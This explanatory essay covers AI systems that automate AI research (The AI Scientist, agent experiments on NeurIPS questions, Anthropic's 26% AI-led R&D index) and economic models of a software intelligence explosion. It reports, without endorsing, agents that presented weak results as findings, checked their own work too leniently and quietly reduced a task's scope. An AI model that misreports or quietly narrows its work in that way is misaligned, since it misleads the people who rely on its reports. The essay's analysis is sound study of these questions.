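Researchers have also built AI systems to do research from the first idea to the finished paper. The best-known is The AI Scientist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described it in *Nature*. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia was a senior author on both this paper and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper.

The system first generates research ideas and discards those that resemble published work. It then writes the code and tries many versions of the experiment, keeping the best one at each stage as the starting point for the next. Finally, it writes the paper and reviews it. To check the automatic reviewer, the researchers compared its verdicts with conference decisions. Its accuracy, adjusted for the unequal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, was 69%, or 66% on papers too recent to have been in its training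 data. Human reviewers score about 66% by the same measure.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

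Passing peer review was less impressive than it sounds, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three average papers would have had about a 97% chance of getting at least one in. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't change the papers. The researchers themselves thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The papers' flaws included naive ideas, faulty code and invented citations. Still, the system used models from 2025 or earlier, and its papers had improved steadily with each new generation of models.

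Peer review is a rather poor test, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a better one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for its own model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

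The agent did all the engineering without help but made little progress on either question. The authors gave its two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. It started with ideas much like those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. It dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. In both cases it left more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

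The researchers told the agent to send its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made and never recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper. So in these experiments, AI could often recognise bad research but couldn't use the criticism to produce good research.

The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The result doesn't seem to depend on a single model, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions. But it may depend on the generation of models. In Prime Intellect's contest, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap and Fable 5 later closed 82% of it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with Fable 5.

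This failure and the 97% in Anthropic's experiment both came from agents that worked on open research questions and could run their own experiments. But Anthropic's agents could see after every attempt whether they were getting closer, while the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as progress, and they chose too low a standard.

### Other benchmarks

Tests of narrower research skills have quickly become outdated. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. PaperBench is harder because the agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 21% in early 2025, and that on a subset of the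 papers it scored 27%, compared with 41% for people. That review found no later results, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

Agents of that period also outperformed human experts on AI research tasks with short time limits, but did worse than them when both had much longer. In Prime Intellect's contest, Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, which suggests that agents are getting better at using extra time, at least on tasks with a clear score.

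Open-ended science remains difficult for agents. *Into the Unknown*, an October 2026 benchmark, has agents write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories. The papers' own authors proposed the directions, so the agents didn't have to choose a problem. The follow-ups were still unreliable and incomplete. The agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely backed out of failing approaches and quietly reduced the scope of the task, and running for longer didn't reliably help. The benchmark doesn't cover AI research, but the failures closely resemble those in the NeurIPS experiment.

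Adding more agents does not always help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that teams of agents have performed worse than their best member in some tests, and that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. A lab that ran thousands of copies of the same model might get many versions of the same few ideas.

### What it means that Claude leads 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. Unlike benchmarks, the index measures the work Claude does on the job. It was 26% in August, up from below 1% in February.

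The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most here:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task while a person directs it closely.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
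- At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution and put it to use by itself.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new way of filtering data has made a model worse at mathematics. Claude is collaborating if the researcher suggests each experiment and Claude runs it, and leading if the researcher asks the question and Claude returns a tested explanation. It would reach AL5 only if it noticed the problem and fixed it without anyone asking. Anthropic found no area of its research where this happens.

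Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26% led by Claude. Most of the work, about two thirds, was therefore still done under close human direction. Anthropic had some 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, or nearly six per employee.

Anthropic took these figures from internal records, including staff messages on the chat service Slack. Unlike a benchmark, such records show who did what on real projects. But someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and a lab that hands Claude many routine jobs could raise the figure without Claude getting any better at research. The index measures shares of work, and a quarter of the work could easily produce much less than a quarter of the progress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says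 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to dismiss than the 26% figure itself. Some of the rise may come from staff learning to delegate, but in August they were trusting Claude with whole tasks they had done themselves in February.

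Outsiders can check little of this. METR's evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it might help competitors.

### The work people still do

Every successful search so far has depended on people to design the score. Mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). They often noticed a missing requirement only when they saw the results.

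Google researchers had a similar experience when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they set up the scoring, ran a small search, checked the results on measures the search hadn't seen, worked out why performance on those measures lagged behind the score, and then ran a larger search. People did nearly all the work needed to make AlphaEvolve's searches useful.

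People also decide which results to believe. A score from a small training run may be a fluke, a trick or an effect that disappears in larger models, as it partly did for the method from Anthropic's 97% experiment. The evidence on how well AI does this is mixed. Fable 5 handled random variation well in Prime Intellect's contest, but the agents in *Into the Unknown* accepted work that experts found unreliable. AI models may be better at checking numbers than arguments.

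Choosing which problem to work on is the part of research that AI has taken over least. In one study, reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that when experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the projects based on the researchers' ideas. Anthropic thinks its people still have an advantage in research taste, but suspects that taste may be a skill like any other, which models fail at for a while and then learn.

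Some researchers are trying to train models directly to do AI research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposes research ideas, a second system turns them into code and runs them, and the results serve as the reward that trains the model to propose better ones. This is the same self-training loop, with an experiment as the verifier, so it favours ideas that show gains quickly.

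## When would each improvement speed up the next?

If AI could do all of AI research, including the choices that people still make, progress would get faster at once, because a lab could run far more AI researchers than it now has staff. It is much less clear whether progress would keep getting faster. Every software improvement lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. I. J. Good took it for granted that the first effect is stronger.

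*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the problem with a lab whose chips can run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, three times as many, the two researchers need three months. If the requirement triples again, to 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

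If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. At the break-even point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy, and researchers have since applied it to AI:

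$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, or how much AI work a lab gets out of each chip. $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it rises.
- $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive that labour is.
- $\lambda$ reflects people duplicating each other's work. At $\lambda=1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At $\lambda=0.6$, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast.
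- $\beta$ reflects ideas getting harder to find. At $\beta=0.4$, the same group of researchers achieves about 24% less percentage growth each time $A$ doubles.

If $L$ stays the same, $A$ grows by a smaller percentage every year. Most fields have avoided this by employing more and more researchers.

AI could get round it without hiring anyone. Let $C$ be the computing power that a lab uses to run its AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then $L=C\cdot A$, because software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

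$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Dividing by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ fixed, the percentage growth rate rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. If the two are equal, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the rate falls.

Take $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$. When $A$ doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.6}$, or 1.52, and the harder ideas multiply it by $2^{-0.4}$, or 0.76. The net effect is a growth rate 1.15 times as high, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. In general, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the time for infinitely many doublings is

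$$\frac{12}{1-2^{-0.2}}\approx 93\ \text{months}$$

Swapping the two values makes each doubling take 15% longer than the last.

| | $\lambda=0.6$, $\beta=0.4$ | $\lambda=0.4$, $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20 years |

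The model must break down before month 93, since a finite number of chips can't do an infinite amount of work, but it can still be useful. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord compares it to a model of exponential growth, which can describe the early part of a process very well even though the process later levels off.

Researchers often summarize the balance between the two effects as $r=\lambda/\beta$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Ord instead uses $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, which has the same threshold but can take a different value. In the first worked case, $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Here $r$ always means $\lambda/\beta$, as it does for Eth and Davidson.

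Two processes with the same $r$ can also accelerate at different rates. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.67$, $r$ is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, instead of 13% less.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ before anyone has automated AI research. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, $r$ is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

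Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made early estimates of $r$ in 2024. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls their study the most detailed of its time. Their best data came from computer chess, where they estimated $r$ at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a value of 1. They thought the returns to software research might be high enough for explosive growth, but found the evidence inconclusive.

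Eth and Davidson list Epoch AI's central estimates for five fields:

| Field | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling problems | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in their skill. Language models matter most, but for them Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high as for computer vision.

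They made their own, rougher estimate of $r$ for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of people working on software grew by about 7% a year, so $r$ would be around 4. They recommend treating that figure with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the data leave out. Counting the gains from better post-training as well as better pretraining could double $r$. Counting new abilities, as well as cheaper versions of old ones, could double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. But labs made their past discoveries while their computing power for experiments grew every year, so Eth and Davidson lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. Researchers also disagree about whether more labour can make up for scarce compute. The adjustments are reasonable, but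 they are judgement calls, and each is big enough to decide whether $r$ is above 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that existing estimates may be too high because they could credit researchers with gains that came from more compute. The estimates also measure only how efficiently labs can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs too. Nobody knows whether $r$ is similar for training and running models. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also question the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Existing estimates give a substantial probability that $r$ is above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but Ho and Whitfill think the data are weak and the models used for estimation are misspecified, so they would rather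 run experiments than debate these estimates.

Two newer estimates are close to 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both staff and experiment compute as research effort. It assumes that efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year, which makes $r$ equal to 1. This calculation is very rough. One estimate of efficiency growth that the paper collects, about 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale, would put $r$ at 0.8. Another, tenfold a year for the whole process, would put it at 2.1.

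Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The largest source of doubt is again how fast efficiency has been improving. Knowing that rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, while knowing everything else in the model would resolve only 24%. An explosion never happened in simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates, but it happened in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Labs could resolve much of the uncertainty about this rate by publishing how much compute they used to train recent models.

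For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses $\lambda=0.75$ and $\beta=2.4$ for technology in general. That makes $r$ about 0.3, so doubling the level of technology takes roughly nine times as much research. $r$ looks much higher for AI software. The best guess is probably close to 1, where a small error would change the answer to whether each improvement speeds up the next.

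### How much progress, and how fast?

Eth and Davidson think that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If those copies were as good as human researchers, the doubling time might quickly fall to a month or two. This initial speed-up would come from the large amount of extra labour, even if each improvement did not speed up the next.

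What happens next depends on $r$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that, as in Eth and Davidson's examples, researchers don't duplicate each other's work ($\lambda=1$).

| $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Gain after one year | Time until a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | takes twice as long | 13-fold | 85 years |
| 0.7 | takes 35% longer | 46-fold | 4.5 years |
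| 1 | takes the same time | 4,096-fold | 10 months |
| 2 | takes 29% less time | infinite after 3.4 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | takes 37% less time | infinite after 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

As $r$ rises from 0.5 to 2, the range Eth and Davidson think plausible with fixed chips, the time to a 1,000-fold gain falls from 85 years to a little over three months. That range is too wide to support a forecast. In the second row, where $r=0.7$, progress slows from the start, so there is no explosion, but the first year still brings a large gain in AI systems that can already do all of AI research. Eth and Davidson compare that gain to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

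When $r$ is above 1, the size of the explosion depends mainly on where it stops. Progress has to end at the physical limits of the hardware, where $r$ would be zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should lie just above human level, since people were presumably the first animals clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. The two also expect the first fully automated researchers to need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while a person grows up, which should leave plenty of room to make training more efficient.

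Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They simulated many possible explosions, with uncertain values for each input. This is a good way to see what follows from a set of guesses, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate. To estimate the ceiling, they interviewed people about ways AI could become more efficient than the brain and asked how large each gain might be. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, one of the two researchers called the resulting limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

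A low $r$ also matters less when the labour comes from outside the loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes very fast growth in the number of AI researchers. Under that assumption, even with an $r$ of 0.3, technology advances about 50-fold in a decade. The same advance would otherwise take more than 300 years.

A fixed stock of chips is a simplification too, because better AI earns money that can buy more chips. Davidson, Basil Halperin and others published a model in 2026 that covers such loops. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the model, describe it as a matrix, a table of numbers showing how strongly each input, such as software, chips or data, speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

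In a simplified version, the strengths of the loops add up. Suppose the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through money added 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together, at 1.1, they could. The loops through money would take longer because they depend on earning revenue and building data centres.

### Why improvement in steps changes the answer

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if AI researchers could benefit from each discovery immediately. But a lab has to find an improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work before the new model can look for further improvements. Ord argued in August 2026 that these steps change the mathematics, and that the most important quantity is the generation time, which is how long one cycle of these steps takes.

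If each generation always takes six months, ten years contain 20 rounds of improvement. Growth may become extremely steep, but 20 finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is.

This holds even if the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Suppose software becomes 2 times more efficient in the first six-month round, 4 times in the second, 16 times in the third and 256 times in the fourth. The average time per doubling falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks, then to about three weeks, but efficiency is still finite at any given date.

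To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop needs infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the gain in that round. Then $A$ becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n \ \text{is finite}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Delta A_n=\infty$$

The first condition is that the rounds get shorter fast enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the rounds still shrink towards zero. The second condition is that the gains add up to more than any finite amount, which can happen even if they don't grow from round to round.

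Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In an extreme example from Ord, round $n$ takes $1/n$ of a year, and $A$ never reaches infinity in a finite time, even if each round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. If round $n$ instead takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year, $A$ does reach infinity in a finite time, even if each round adds only $1/n$. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the rounds.

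Ray Solomonoff, one of the first researchers in AI, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Chip speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AI took over the work of designing chips and the first doubling took two years. The AI researchers, running on the new chips, would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is

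$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=4\ \text{years}$$

Solomonoff's loop reaches infinity in a finite time even though it moves in steps, because each round takes half as long as the last. Ord points out that such a process is unrealistic. Each doubling of chip speed has needed more labour and money than the one before, and a factory needs time to make a new chip however quickly somebody designs it.

The same thing happens to the first worked case, with $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$. Suppose each doubling is one trip around the loop, and the training run makes every trip last at least three months. The first ten doublings go as before and take almost six years. After that, efficiency doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. By month 93, when the continuous model reaches infinity, efficiency has risen about 200,000-fold.

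Ord expects progress to go through roughly three phases. In the first, people do the research and progress is exponential. In the second, AI takes over, the generation time falls, and progress becomes faster than exponential. In the third, the generation time can't fall any further, and progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it reaches some ceiling. If the gain per round kept growing after the generation time had stopped falling, progress would stay faster than exponential for longer, but it still wouldn't reach infinity by any fixed date.

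In economists' standard equation, all growth that is faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up. Ord shows that this comes from raising $A$ to a fixed power. If $dA/dt=A\log A$, for example, growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Economists' models had mostly hidden this possibility. When progress is continuous, such cases occupy only a narrow band between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. But when progress comes in steps that each take a fixed time, no process that is faster than exponential has an asymptote. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is therefore no sign that an asymptote is coming.

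Eth and Davidson had been more optimistic that training time could keep falling. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a lab could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. They concluded that retraining would probably delay an explosion instead of preventing it. Both views can be right, because cutting a training run from three months to a few days would allow a great deal of acceleration but still leave training time well above zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the tools around a fixed model, are already very short, but Ord expects those to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too.

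The objection rules out literal infinity, which hardly anyone expected, but it does little to show that progress would be slow. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

An estimate of $r$ over a few years can't show whether a process has an asymptote, because that depends on how the process behaves at every level of $A$. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that economists have tested these growth models only against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether the equations would still hold if growth were much faster.

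### Efficiency and intelligence

In most of these models, $A$ measures how much AI work a chip can do. When $A$ doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is only as clever as before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of *intelligence*.

This could lead the models to understate the speed-up, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer, and presumably would if that brought faster progress. It could also lead them to overstate it, because unlimited computing power might not help with work that has no reliable way of scoring the result, where self-training already struggles. Efficiency could then rise sharply while AI stayed worse than people at some things.

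Intelligence is hard to put into an equation because it has no natural unit. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line over time, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on which of two reasonable scales is used.

Tadepalli attacks the assumption that numbers can replace ability. In the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. The tasks depend on one another, so plenty of work on one can't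 fully make up for too little on another. An explosion then requires both

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

- $\eta$ is the percentage by which efficiency rises when $A$ rises by 1%. If it is 1, the first condition is simply $r>1$.
- $\mu$ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when $A$ rises by 1%.
- $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another.

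Whichever improves more slowly, efficiency or capability, limits overall progress. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's estimate for the first condition is the 1.07 given above. The estimate for the second is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It comes from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high if the stock of chips is fixed.

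Cunningham and colleagues let more capable models do better research, and ask how much better it would have to be. Their condition multiplies $r$ by two more numbers:

$$r\times\begin{pmatrix}\text{gain in capability}\\ \text{from efficiency}\end{pmatrix}\times\begin{pmatrix}\text{gain in research}\\ \text{from capability}\end{pmatrix}>1$$

In the simpler model, the last two numbers multiply to 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the research labour. Here they have to come from data. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With $r=1$ and a value of 6.5 for the second number, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold it would have had to raise Anthropic's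 research productivity by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas in early 2025 the benefit of AI was hard to distinguish from zero. The index rose by 16 points between those dates, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. At that rate, tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points and multiplies research effort by about 1.9, but the next tripling requires research effort to be multiplied by 3.

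Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the loop may be even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they see ample evidence that the effect of each point has been growing, so the current value could be well above 9%. They don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

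## Could compute, human judgement or harder problems stall the loop?

Research mixes coding, choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and checking results, and AI speeds up some of these much more than others. The growth equation instead represents research as a single kind of labour that AI can multiply without limit.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose AI makes 80% of a lab's work 10 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest. That makes 28 days, so the lab works 3.6 times faster. Engineers call the general formula Amdahl's law:

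$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the work that AI speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster that share gets done. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the other 20 days remain, so the lab can never work more than 5 times faster. In the example, people already spend 71% of the project's time on the work that AI didn't speed up.

The unchanged part of the work can shrink as AI learns to do more. If the next model leaves only 5% unchanged, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 5 times to 20 times. According to Anthropic's own index, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research and development in August 2026. That doesn't necessarily put the limit above 10 times, because people closely directed about two thirds of the work, and AI may not reduce the time they spend directing it.

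Amdahl's law can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that a lab keeps doing the same mix of tasks. With cheap AI labour, a lab might test ten versions of an idea instead of having a senior researcher decide which one to test, though this takes more chips.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

A software intelligence explosion would multiply research labour but not chips. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work. Whether the loop stalls therefore depends heavily on how far extra labour can replace experiment compute.

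Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Q=L^{a}E^{1-a}$$

- $Q$ is the research effort a lab gets from its inputs.
- $L$ is labour, from people or AI, and $E$ is experiment compute.
- $a$ is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1.

With equal weights, $a$ is 0.5, and ten times as much labour raises research effort by a factor of $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2. More labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sets $a$ to 0.55 in a model that Tadepalli borrows. With that value, the factor would be 3.5.

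Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular degree of substitution between the two inputs. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function makes that degree adjustable:

$$Q=\big(a\,L^{\rho}+(1-a)\,E^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a lab that minimises its costs uses $\sigma$% more compute per unit of labour. At $\sigma=1$ the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, like cooks and stoves. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1, and tenfold labour with fixed compute gives

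$$Q=\frac{1}{0.5/10+0.5/1}\approx 1.8$$

| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | no limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The row for 0.5 again follows Amdahl's law, with half of the work not sped up. A lab in that position could run a million AI researchers without tripling its research effort.

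Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Their answer depends on how they measure compute. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI progress could accelerate without more chips. But frontier models keep growing. If a lab gets ten times as many chips and a full-size experiment also needs ten times as much compute, the lab can run only as many of those experiments as before. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this growth, their estimate of $\sigma$ fell to about zero.

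The two estimates imply opposite futures, and the data on compute and wages were too poor to show which is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The central disagreement is whether a small experiment can show that an idea will work in a large model. Anthropic found in its experiment on weak supervisors that sometimes it can't.

This is why Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments in their article for Epoch AI. A lab could randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

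The survey would be cheap but probably not very informative. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.41-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33-fold if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. The difference becomes obvious only when labour increases about tenfold, so experiments with large numbers of AI agents seem more promising.

### Where better algorithms come from

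Some methods save little or no compute in a small model but a lot in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this was true of some of the biggest improvements. One was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, on which today's language models are based. Another was a better rule for dividing training compute between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

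Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as gains of about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over a decade, those rates would compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier considered progress that depends on scale and found its effect negligible, so the estimates depend on the method used.

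If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a shortage of chips would make it harder both to benefit from new algorithms and to discover them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

$$\text{capability}=\min(A,T)\times T$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. A further increase to 1,000 has no effect until the lab gets more compute.

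But labs may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues think that a lab with a fixed stock of chips might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody has shown that enough such algorithms exist.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small. In an example with invented numbers, a lab trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. The old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To see what would have happened without more chips, the lab should test the new methods at the 2025 scale, where, in this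 example, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

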